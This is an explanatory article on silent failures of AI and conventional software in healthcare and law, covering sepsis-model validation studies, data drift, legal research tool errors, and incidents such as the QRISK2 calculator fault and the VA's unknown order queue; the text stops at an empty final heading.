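# Silent failure of AI systems in healthcare and law: causes, detection and disclosure

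## What counts as a silent failure

A silent failure occurs when an AI system in everyday use gives wrong or degraded output without any sign to the user that something is wrong. When software freezes, shows an error message or refuses a request, the user loses time but knows to look elsewhere. Hospitals and law firms now rely on software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, reads scans, drafts notes and answers legal questions, and its output can look the same whether it is right or wrong.

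Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and shows an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. If a patient is developing sepsis but the score stays below the threshold, no alert appears, and the screen looks as it would for a patient who is well. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the model at three hospitals around Boston. In 38% of the 1,049 hospital stays with sepsis, the score did not reach the threshold in the eight hours before onset. The hospitals were running the model in shadow mode, so it scored real patients but clinicians did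 not see the scores.

Legal research tools can fail just as quietly. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a research assistant from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. The answer named *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision with a real citation, but Judge Wilgarten never existed and a different judge wrote the opinion. In an answer on abortion law, the same tool stated a test that the US Supreme Court had discarded in 2022 and cited a real case that no court had overturned. Citing a real source for a claim it does not support is called misgrounding, and inventing a source is called fabrication. Magesh and colleagues consider errors that come with a genuine citation potentially more dangerous than invented cases. A lawyer can expose an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real case and compare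 it with the claim to find the error.

### Fault, error and failure

In 2004, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues defined a failure in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. They defined an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of the error.

Suppose a laboratory starts to report a blood test in a new unit and nobody adjusts the sepsis model. The mismatch is a fault, and it lies dormant until a patient has that test. The model then receives a wrong number, which is an error. If the score comes out too low and a patient with sepsis gets no alert, that is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because the other inputs may outweigh the wrong one.

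Avizienis and colleagues also sort failures by whether the system warns the user. A failure is signalled if a mechanism that checks the system's service detects it and warns the user, and unsignalled otherwise. These mechanisms can themselves go wrong, either by warning when nothing has failed or by giving no warning when something has.

In the 2004 scheme, a "silent failure" occurs when a system delivers nothing. Writers on AI now use the phrase for almost the opposite case, in which the information arrives on time and in its usual form but is wrong. In the 2004 scheme, this is an unsignalled failure of content.

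Recent papers disagree on what makes a failure silent. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) call a failure silent when a wrong prediction comes with a high confidence score. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) asks whether any measurement in place can distinguish the failing state from a healthy one. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) looks at the organisation and counts every error signal that never reaches a human in a form they can act on. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure invisible if the user did not catch it or respond to it.

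Under the last of these definitions, whether a failure is silent depends on how carefully the user checks. A lawyer who opens *Luther v. Locke* and sees a different judge's name from the one in the answer has made the failure visible, while for a hurried colleague with the same answer it stays invisible. It is better to classify the failure by whether the output carried a warning. This answer carried none, so the failure was silent for both lawyers, even though one of them caught it. If a tool marks an answer as doubtful and the user ignores the mark, the failure was signalled.

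Bajaj classes 53% of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only weeks or months later, through audits, complaints or manual review. This figure is not a rate for systems in use, because the public record leaves out failures that nobody has found.

### Two silences

Silent failure differs from non-disclosure, in which a person or organisation knows of a fault or limit in a system and does not tell the people who rely on it. Either can occur without the other.

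*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who received a negative result in January 2019 from HeartFlow, a company that analyses heart scans. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a further scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow reported the event to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, even though it traced the mistake to one of its analysts and not to the software. The paper also imagines the opposite case, in which a triage tool works badly but the doctors who notice ignore the tool and nobody reports the problem.

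Warnings can also go unread. Wu studied a single AI assistant that Wu built and operates. One of its components could not find a file it needed and fell back to a cruder mode for five days. A line in the log recorded the change, but nobody read it.

| | Word reaches someone who needs it | Word does not get through |
|---|---|---|
| **System gives no signal** | Nothing marked the HeartFlow result as wrong, but the company reported it to the regulator | The triage tool imagined by Babic and colleagues: no warning from the software, no report from the doctors |
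| **System gives a signal** | A legal research tool declines to answer, and the lawyer sees the refusal | The log entry in Wu's assistant, unread for five days |

A failure recorded only in an unread log entry is silent, but it is not strictly non-disclosure, because nobody knows about it. It becomes non-disclosure if an operator reads the entry and tells no one. Either way, the person relying on the output gets no warning, so a failure that only technical staff can see is still silent for the user. The remedies differ, because a system that gives no signal needs better checks, while people who know about a failure and do not disclose it need a duty to do so and somebody to enforce it.

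### The tools

Two of the four kinds of software that matter here are risk predictors and image readers. Risk predictors, such as the sepsis model, turn a patient's record into a score or an alert, and they can fail silently by showing no alert at all. Image readers sort scans and photographs into classes, such as benign or malignant for a skin lesion, and may assign high confidence to the wrong class.

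Tools built on language models write clinical notes and answer legal questions, and their mistakes appear in fluent prose. Wu calls this failure "fail-plausible". In Wu's assistant, an error page ended up in a stored file, and the language model turned it into an industry analysis of a platform crisis that had never happened.

Scoring and forensic software produces figures, such as predictions of reoffending, that others treat as evidence. Bajaj includes the UK Post Office's Horizon system among AI failures, which uses the term loosely, because Horizon was conventional accounting software. But the case shows the harm that can result when a court relies on a computer's figures. The false discrepancies Horizon reported led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices.

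### Measuring accuracy

To say that a tool fails too often, one needs to count. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Applied to 1,000 hospital visits, their rates for the University of Michigan give roughly these numbers:

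| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| **No alert** | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| **Total** | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the tool flags (25 of 41, or about 60%). Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag (796 of 959, or 83%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (25 of 188, or 13%), and it depends heavily on how common sepsis is. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield a positive predictive value of about 47%.

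Some measures make a tool for a rare illness look better than it is. Of the 812 patients without an alert, 98% did not develop sepsis, but a tool that never gave an alert would score 96% on the same measure. The 163 false alarms are also wrong outputs that arrive without a warning, but an alert sends somebody to the bedside, where they may notice the mistake. The 16 missed patients matter more for silent failure because no alert prompts anyone to check on them.

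The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the illness has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so it does not depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Michigan's figure was 0.82. The result varies with which scores are counted. Tuttle and colleagues obtained 0.86 when they took the highest relevant score from each hospital stay, and 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, as a clinician sees them.

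Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients given a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 should turn out to be ill. The measure applies directly only to tools that state probabilities. Tuttle and colleagues point out that the Epic score does not, since a higher score means higher risk but does not give an absolute probability. Good calibration also does not prevent silent failures, and Bungert and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated image reader can produce many of them. If a tool is right in 95% of the cases to which it gives 95% confidence, it is still wrong in one in twenty, and it gives those wrong answers the same confidence as the right ones.

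### Four hard cases

If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of disease and the patient turns out not to have it, that is not by itself a failure. The forecast also implied a 20% chance of no disease, so a single patient cannot show that the number was wrong. Babic and colleagues use this example to show why the regulator's idea of a malfunction is a poor fit for tools that give probabilities.

The missed sepsis alert is a silent failure, even if the tool misses no more patients than its developer said it would. The alert is also based on a score, but the hospital has turned that score into a yes or a no, and "no" is wrong for a patient who goes on to develop sepsis. Whether the tool misses too many patients is a separate question. Avizienis and colleagues use the term "dependability failure" for failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

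In another example from Babic and colleagues, a tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are ill. This is a silent failure, although no single forecast proves it. If the forecasts were sound and the patients independent, the expected number of ill patients would be 80, with a standard deviation of 4. Thirty is more than twelve standard deviations below that, too far to be explained by chance. Yet a doctor who treats three of these patients and finds at most one of them ill has seen a result that would occur about one time in ten with a sound tool. Only someone who collects the results can detect the fault, so a reporting system that works case by case will miss it. Changing every forecast to 30% would fix the calibration in this group, but the AUROC would still be 0.5, because the tool would still not separate the ill from the healthy.

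A tool that was poor from its first day does not fit the engineering definition well, because Avizienis and colleagues describe failure as a transition from correct to incorrect service, and such a tool never delivered correct service. But they also accept that a service may fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis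 by billing codes, a definition the Michigan team thought imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

So the model may have met its own specification and still fallen short of what a ward needs. The standard should be the performance that users had good reason to expect, because they are the ones who get no warning. By that standard, a tool that was poor from the start is a silent failure. It is also hard to detect, because its accuracy never drops and comparing it with its past performance won't reveal the problem.

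A developer may describe a tool's limitation in a manual that nobody reads. If the tool then produces a wrong output because of that limitation, the failure is still silent, because users cannot tell from the manual which outputs are wrong. But the developer did disclose the limitation, so it is not guilty of non-disclosure, even if the manual was a poor way to tell users.

The second version of the sepsis model has such a limit. Epic recommends disregarding its scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores varied too much in its internal tests. Wong and colleagues followed this recommendation in their 2026 study and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and are not among the 41 patients in the table. A nurse who doesn't know the rule may be reassured when no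 alert appears in that hour. If the hospital knew the rule and did not tell the ward, the hospital is responsible for the non-disclosure.

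## Loss of accuracy when patients, practice or data change

A predictive model is a formula that its developer fits to data from past patients and then leaves unchanged. As a hospital admits different patients, adopts new treatments and replaces its equipment, the formula may become less accurate. This is called drift, and it leads to silent failures because the model keeps producing scores on time and in their usual form. A model can also be inaccurate from its first day at a hospital if that hospital differs from the ones that supplied the data.

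### Four kinds of drift

Let x stand for everything the model reads about a patient, such as age, temperature and blood results, and y for the outcome, such as sepsis or no sepsis. The probability of each combination of readings and outcome splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is the distribution of readings x among patients who come to the hospital. A risk model estimates P(y|x), the probability of outcome y in a patient with readings x.

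Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. A perfect estimate of P(y|x) would remain correct after the shift. But real models tend to be least reliable for the kinds of patients that were rare in the training data, so accuracy falls if those patients become common.

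Label shift occurs when an illness becomes more or less common but ill patients look the same as before. An outbreak is the usual example. If the probability is split the other way, as P(y) P(x|y), only P(y) changes. P(y|x) changes too, because a patient with the same readings is more likely to have the illness when it is common.

Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given a patient's readings. It can happen even if the illness is as common as before. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) cites models of heart disease risk that lost their calibration as statins came into use. If a drug lowers the risk for people with given readings, a model built before the drug came into use will overstate their risk.

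A hospital can also change how it records a data field while its patients stay the same. In a supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly lost accuracy when the hospital switched its data software from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. They also cite an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around the time the US switched diagnostic codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10. In one in six diagnostic categories, the apparent frequency of the condition immediately shifted by more than 20%. A programming error can distort a field in the same way.

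### Why the scores look as confident as before

If the probability of an outcome given a patient's readings (P(y|x)) changes, a fixed formula still gives the old score for those readings, because the calculation doesn't use the outcomes of recent patients. Any confidence figure comes from the same calculation, so it is not an independent check.

AI systems also give answers for inputs unlike their training data. The 2026 review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition for software that classifies skin lesions. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight, was 82.0% on familiar kinds of image and 58.8% on a set closer to the variety seen in a clinic. Diagnoses missing from the training data were particularly difficult. Many classifiers divide 100% of their confidence among a fixed list of diagnoses, so they label an unlisted disease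 as one of the listed ones, sometimes with high confidence.

### When the illness becomes rarer

Label shift can make alerts much less trustworthy even if sensitivity and specificity do not move. The formula for positive predictive value, with prevalence as the share of patients who have the illness, shows by how much:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

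The 2026 study of Epic's second version found a sensitivity of 0.60, a specificity of 0.83 and a prevalence of 4.1% at Michigan. The positive predictive value, or the share of alerts that are true cases, is therefore 0.0246 / (0.0246 + 0.1630), or about 0.13. If prevalence halves to 2.05% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it falls to 0.0123 / (0.0123 + 0.1665), or about 0.07. A nurse would then find one true case in about 15 alerts instead of one in about eight, even though the model has not changed.

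Correct alerts drop from 25 to 12 per 1,000 visits, but false alarms rise slightly, so the total number of alerts falls by only about 5%, from 188 to 179. A manager who watched only the total would see little sign of the lost correct alerts.

A model's predicted probabilities can also become wrong when a disease is more common in its new setting. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. If nothing else differs, each patient's odds of sepsis are 2.25 times higher at the second hospital (0.25 divided by 0.111), so a patient to whom the model gives a 30% risk would actually have a risk of about 49%. Because the odds rise by the same factor for everyone, the ranking of patients stays the same and so does the AUROC. A study they cite followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years and found a similar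 pattern. The models' calibration worsened, but a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed this because the models still ranked patients about as well as before.

In practice, prevalence seldom changes alone. In the same study, MetroHealth in Cleveland had less than half of Michigan's rate of sepsis, but its positive predictive value was higher, at 20%, because the model's specificity there was 0.96. The calculation shows only the effect of prevalence, so a hospital still needs to measure sensitivity and specificity on its own patients.

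### The first version of the Epic model

Evidence about drift can concern transfer, meaning whether a model works as well at a new hospital as it did where its developer built it, or change over time at the same hospital. Detecting change over time takes at least two measurements, made in the same way at different times, and most studies of the Epic sepsis model have only one.

Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. One input was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after the doctor had recognised the problem. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan account that Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. In effect,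 Epic had built the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

In their 2021 validation, Wong and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. At the alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it produced alerts in 18% of all stays. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

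Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the gap between the study's AUROC of 0.63 and Epic's own figures came from the study's stricter definition of sepsis and earlier cut-off for useful alerts. The rest is consistent with poor transfer to Michigan. The study cannot show a decline over time, because nobody had measured the model there in the same way before.

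*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on transfer. It reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the first version of the model. The review includes results from one research team that tested the model at nine hospitals in a single network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54, only slightly better than chance, to 0.72. The two lowest results came from the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of admissions. AUROC does not depend directly on prevalence, so a more likely explanation is that these hospitals treated more complicated patients.

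The first version of Epic's sepsis model did poorly in emergency departments too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two public hospitals in Houston in 2023. The alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within the six-hour window that Epic recommended, and 7.6% of alerts were correct by that standard. Counting any sepsis during the hospital stay raised these figures to 41.5% and 31.4%. The researchers think the makeup of their patients, most of them Hispanic or Black, probably contributed to the poor results, but they did not test this. This study also measured accuracy only once, so it is evidence of how well the model transferred to these hospitals but not of whether its accuracy declined over time.

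### The pause at Michigan in April 2020

The best-known episode in the model's history involved a change over time. The University of Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared a week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with a week three weeks after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals also had 35% fewer patients, as they cancelled planned operations.

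The share rose partly because healthier patients left. If the 6,634 patients in the later week had generated the earlier week's 953 alerts a day, the share would have been 14%. But the number of alerts rose by 43%, to 1,363 a day, so the remaining patients must have had higher scores.

It is less certain whether those alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that switched the model off, call them spurious and attribute them to concept drift, in this case a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever had been a sign of bacterial infection, but now it was often a sign of a virus. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. They did not measure accuracy, and they point out that the patients still in hospital were sicker on average. The events of April 2020 therefore show that the inputs and scores changed over time, and they give a plausible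 reason for a loss of accuracy, but these counts do not establish that accuracy fell.

The nurses noticed because the model produced more alerts. A shift that lowered the scores would have produced fewer alerts, giving staff no reason to complain.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version, which combines many small decision trees. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. The new version did better than the first version at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

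| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visits with sepsis** | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| **Sepsis that began in the emergency department** | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| **AUROC** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **Score needed to catch 60% of cases** | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| **Positive predictive value at that score** | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The fourth row matters most for silent failure because a score of 30 means different things in different hospitals. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. At Michigan, that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, because catching 60% took a threshold of 14. At Emory, where catching 60% took a threshold of 37, it would have caught more than 60%, with more false alarms. A hospital that used Emory's threshold on a ward like Michigan's would miss more patients,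 and the only visible effect would be fewer alerts.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at predicting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that starts during a hospital stay. The two sites where most cases began in the emergency department had the highest AUROC. The differences between sites persisted after local tuning. Each site collected its data immediately after switching to the new version, so the study did not measure how accuracy changes over the years.

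Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

### Apparent drops in accuracy

Accuracy can also seem to fall when only the method of measurement has changed. From the same hospital stays, Tuttle and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.86 when counting by patient and 0.62 when counting by prediction. Two things raise the by-patient figure. First, for a patient with sepsis, the method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Second, for a patient without sepsis, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays were typically under five hours, against almost seven days for patients with sepsis, which left little time for a false alarm.

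To count by prediction, researchers take the highest score from the past two hours, every hour, and check whether sepsis begins in the next eight. This method gave 24 false alerts for each correct one, although the ratio depends on the time windows the researchers choose. The hospitals used the general version of the model without local tuning, so the 0.62 may not apply to hospitals that have tuned it.

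A model's measured accuracy also depends on how the illness is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained second version of a sepsis prediction model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. On the same 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.94 under the definition the US government uses to judge hospital quality, 0.89 under the one common in research and 0.85 under one for public health surveillance. A hospital that changed definitions between two audits could therefore record a drop of 0.09 without any drift.

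Unlike the other studies of the model, Dutta and colleagues also tracked its accuracy from week to week. They detected no decline between March and August 2024, although the model had been trained on data from patients seen in early 2023. This is reassuring, but the study covered less than six months, with no upheaval like that of 2020, and a hospital may keep a model for years.

Other models, tracked for longer, have lost accuracy over time. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths remained useful for more than a year and then slowly became less accurate. They also cite heart surgery risk models that deteriorated on UK data from 2012 to 2019. There is strong evidence that the Epic model transfers unevenly. It may also decline gradually, but this is largely untested.

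### Scanners and imaging protocols

Software that reads medical images is sensitive to how a hospital produces them. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports on a survey of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% were less accurate on images from outside their original data and almost a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUROC. The review attributes the losses mainly to differences in scanner hardware, imaging protocols and patients. Since all three may differ between hospitals, the figures don't show how much accuracy an algorithm would lose from a change of scanner alone.

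Two older studies in the supplement by Finlayson and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause. In one, a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays relied on traces of the scanner's make and model. Its accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers compared patients matched on these and similar factors. If a hospital tends to send likely fractures to one machine, traces of that machine help predict a fracture until the hospital replaces it. In the other study, researchers photographed the same skin lesions before and after marking them with a surgical pen. The specificity of a commercial melanoma detector differed by up to 40% depending on the marks. Because the lesions were identical, the ink was responsible, and a clinic could cause the same failure by changing how its staff prepare patients.

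### Harm to patients

These models miss many patients and often warn too late. In Houston, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

No one knows how many patients have been harmed because a sepsis model lost accuracy. Wong and colleagues did not design their 2026 study to measure deaths, and Ostermayer and colleagues could not assess how the alert's timing affected patients. A missed alert harms a patient only if staff would have acted on it and did not recognise the illness in time without it. Many staff do recognise it, so a sensitivity of 33% does not mean that two-thirds of patients with sepsis went untreated.

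Efforts to reduce false alarms can add to the risk. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts and simulated a rule that mutes them for eight hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues applied such a rule to their own data, the AUROC calculated per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A patient may set off a false alarm early in the stay, and the rule then hides the alert that would have come as sepsis approached. A hospital that adopts the rule needs another way to monitor patients whose alerts are muted.

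No one collects the cases centrally, either. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* noted that Epic's sepsis tool did not need FDA review before hospitals used it, and that no formal system monitored its safety across sites. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) states that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools they deploy, but it gives no count.

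The Houston study and the 2026 validation also could not detect every case the model missed, because both counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If neither the model nor a doctor suspected sepsis in a patient who had it, the data would show that patient as not having sepsis, and the missing alert would count as correct.

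## Software faults and unannounced updates

An AI system can also go wrong when its patients and their illnesses haven't changed, because someone has made a mistake in the software around the model or changed part of the system. Such a fault usually begins on the day someone installs new code. A programmer can repair it, but until then it can be as hard to notice as drift.

### From the record to the ward

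A sepsis alert depends on several pieces of software. A feed copies test results from the patient's record, and a mapping assigns each result to one of the model's inputs. The model calculates a score, and a threshold determines whether the score triggers an alert. A screen displays the alert, and a delivery system sends it to someone who can act on it. Any of these steps can fail without an error message, as the invented examples below illustrate.

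| Link | Possible fault | What the staff see |
|---|---|---|
| **Input feed** | The laboratory connection drops, and the software fills the gap with a normal value | A score that is too low |
| **Field mapping** | The software reads one blood test as another | A score based on the wrong number |
| **Model** | An update installs the wrong version | A score in the usual range |
| **Threshold** | A new version spreads its scores differently, but the hospital keeps the old threshold | More or fewer alerts than before |
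| **Display** | The calculation stops, and the screen keeps the morning's score | A plausible score that is hours old |
| **Delivery** | Alerts go to an account that nobody checks | No alert on the ward, but "sent" in the log |

Software usually checks the form of a value but not whether it is correct. It may reject a missing temperature or a score of 400, but it will accept a normal blood count that was not measured from any patient. A developer who tests only the model, using stored data, will also miss faults in the other five links.

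The best-documented faults of this kind come from conventional software rather than AI. Of the next three cases, one involves a fixed statistical formula and the other two involve no prediction. They are still relevant because AI tools rely on the same kinds of feeds, mappings and delivery systems.

### Heart risk scores in general practice

QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and GPs in England use it to decide whom to offer statins. ClinRisk developed the formula, and the software supplier TPP built it into SystmOne, a record system used in about 2,600 GP practices. QRISK2 and SystmOne use different codes for medical record entries. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reported that some codes were already missing before TPP integrated the tool, and that mistakes in translating between the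 two sets added to the problem. The calculator could therefore work from an incorrect medical history and still show an ordinary percentage.

In NHS England's letter to the affected practices, *In full*, Geddes (2016) explained that the fault arose when the calculator filled in its fields from the patient's record. GPs who cleared the fields and typed in the details got the right score, as did anyone who used the online version. Comparing the automatic and manual scores for the same patient could have exposed the fault, but doctors had no reason to calculate the score twice.

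Scores from TPP's QRisk2 calculator may have been wrong from 2009 until TPP identified the errors in April 2016. GPs then received lists of around 20 patients with incorrect scores, and Pulse, a magazine for GPs, first reported the problem. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, publicly confirmed it on 12 May, according to Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016). By the time TPP had a fix in June, the estimated number of patients affected had grown to about 100 per practice, or up to 270,000 people.

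The MHRA (2016) called the overall risk to patients low. TPP said most of the errors were too small to change anyone's treatment, though it said so before GPs had reviewed their patients. Even a small error matters near a cut-off. National guidance recommends offering statins above a risk of 10% if lifestyle changes are not enough, so an error of one percentage point could determine whether a patient at 9.5% is offered them.

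NHS England asked practices to search for past cases the fault may have affected (a "look-back"), starting with patients who were not on statins but whose new score was 20% or more. It also told them to inform everyone whose score had been wrong by a clinically significant amount. But the new scores used current data, so a score could be higher only because the patient had grown older. For patients already on statins, the drug had lowered their cholesterol, and nobody could work out what their score would have been without it.

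### Undelivered orders at Veterans Affairs

In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) moved a hospital in Spokane, Washington, to a new electronic health record from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. To order a scan or a follow-up visit, a doctor chose a destination from a drop-down list, which included some that did not match the order. If the doctor picked one, the software accepted the order as successful and sent it to an "unknown queue", which hospital staff did not know about and could not open directly.

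The VA inspector general's report *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) cites more than 11,000 undelivered orders by June 2021. The new system gave no alert when an order failed, whereas the hospital's old system showed an alert if an order was invalid and did not let the doctor sign it.

Patients noticed first, when some asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported missing orders, and Cerner's staff found more than 2,000 the next day. To fix the fault, Cerner removed the unmatched destinations in September 2021 and added an alert for doctors in February 2022. In June 2022 the executive in charge of the programme said the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 that morning. The VA OIG (2022) testified on 27 July that hundreds of orders had still been in the queue that month.

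VA's clinical reviewers made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events, two of them major. In one, an order for psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide went to the queue, and nobody scheduled the visit. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and a plan to use it. VA's deputy secretary attributed most unfulfilled orders to human error, such as data-entry mistakes. The VA OIG rejected this explanation, and its reasoning is persuasive, because the software offered the invalid destinations and then accepted them.

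This case also involved non-disclosure, by both Cerner and VA's leaders. Cerner's customers had discussed problems with the queue on its help forum as early as 2014, but the inspectors found no evidence that the company had given VA usable information before the switch. Cerner later produced a document claiming that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader denied knowing about it. VA's leaders learned in late 2021 that patients had been harmed, yet in April 2022 the programme's executive director told Congress that there was no evidence of harm.

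### The divorce-form calculator

People who divorce in England and Wales disclose their finances to the court on Form E. The Ministry of Justice's online version calculated each person's net assets, but a faulty formula left out certain debts, so some people looked richer than they were. According to *Family Justice*, a minister's statement to Parliament (Vara, 2016), the formula was online from April 2011 to January 2012, and again from April 2014 to December 2015 after a later version of the form reintroduced the fault.

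Nicola Matheson-Durrant of the Family Law Clinic in Ascot noticed that a client's figures were wrong, according to The Independent's *Divorce error on form caused by UK Government software glitch*. The ministry heard of the fault on 10 December 2015 and corrected the form, Form E, four days later, but did not immediately see what the fault meant for past cases. Court staff then checked 36,527 cases and found a wrong total in 3,638. Of these, 2,235 had already closed, and on 21 January 2016 the minister announced that the ministry would write to everyone involved in them. Form E is filled in early in a case and the parties often dispute or update it, so a wrong total did not necessarily change the settlement.

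The solicitor Kim Beatson said in New Law Journal's *Divorce form E* (2015) that the fault was unlikely to affect family lawyers, because they tended not to use the ministry's version and would check the sums anyway. The risk therefore fell mainly on people without a lawyer. The ministry's first search missed another calculator error in an older form, which Family Law's *Errors in old Form E1 version* later reported.

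### Risk scores in US federal prisons

The Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to estimate each prisoner's risk of reoffending. Only prisoners whom the tool places in the minimal or low category can earn early release by taking part in certain programmes (WUNC, *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners*, 2022).

The bureau began using version 1.2 in January 2020, after the Attorney General had approved it. But the bureau's scoring sheets contained "typos", according to Hamilton's written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2022), so staff were not using the approved version. Testing the approved version would not have revealed the errors, because the bureau introduced them when copying it.

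A 2018 law requires the Justice Department to review the tool every year and publish the result. The National Institute of Justice's first review, *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), appeared a year after scoring began. According to the institute's fourth review, it documented discrepancies in how the bureau scored, coded and specified the risk items. The bureau then moved to a corrected version, but WUNC reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 people had still ended up in the wrong risk category. A prisoner whose category is too high can lose the chance of early release.

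### Injury reports after an AI update

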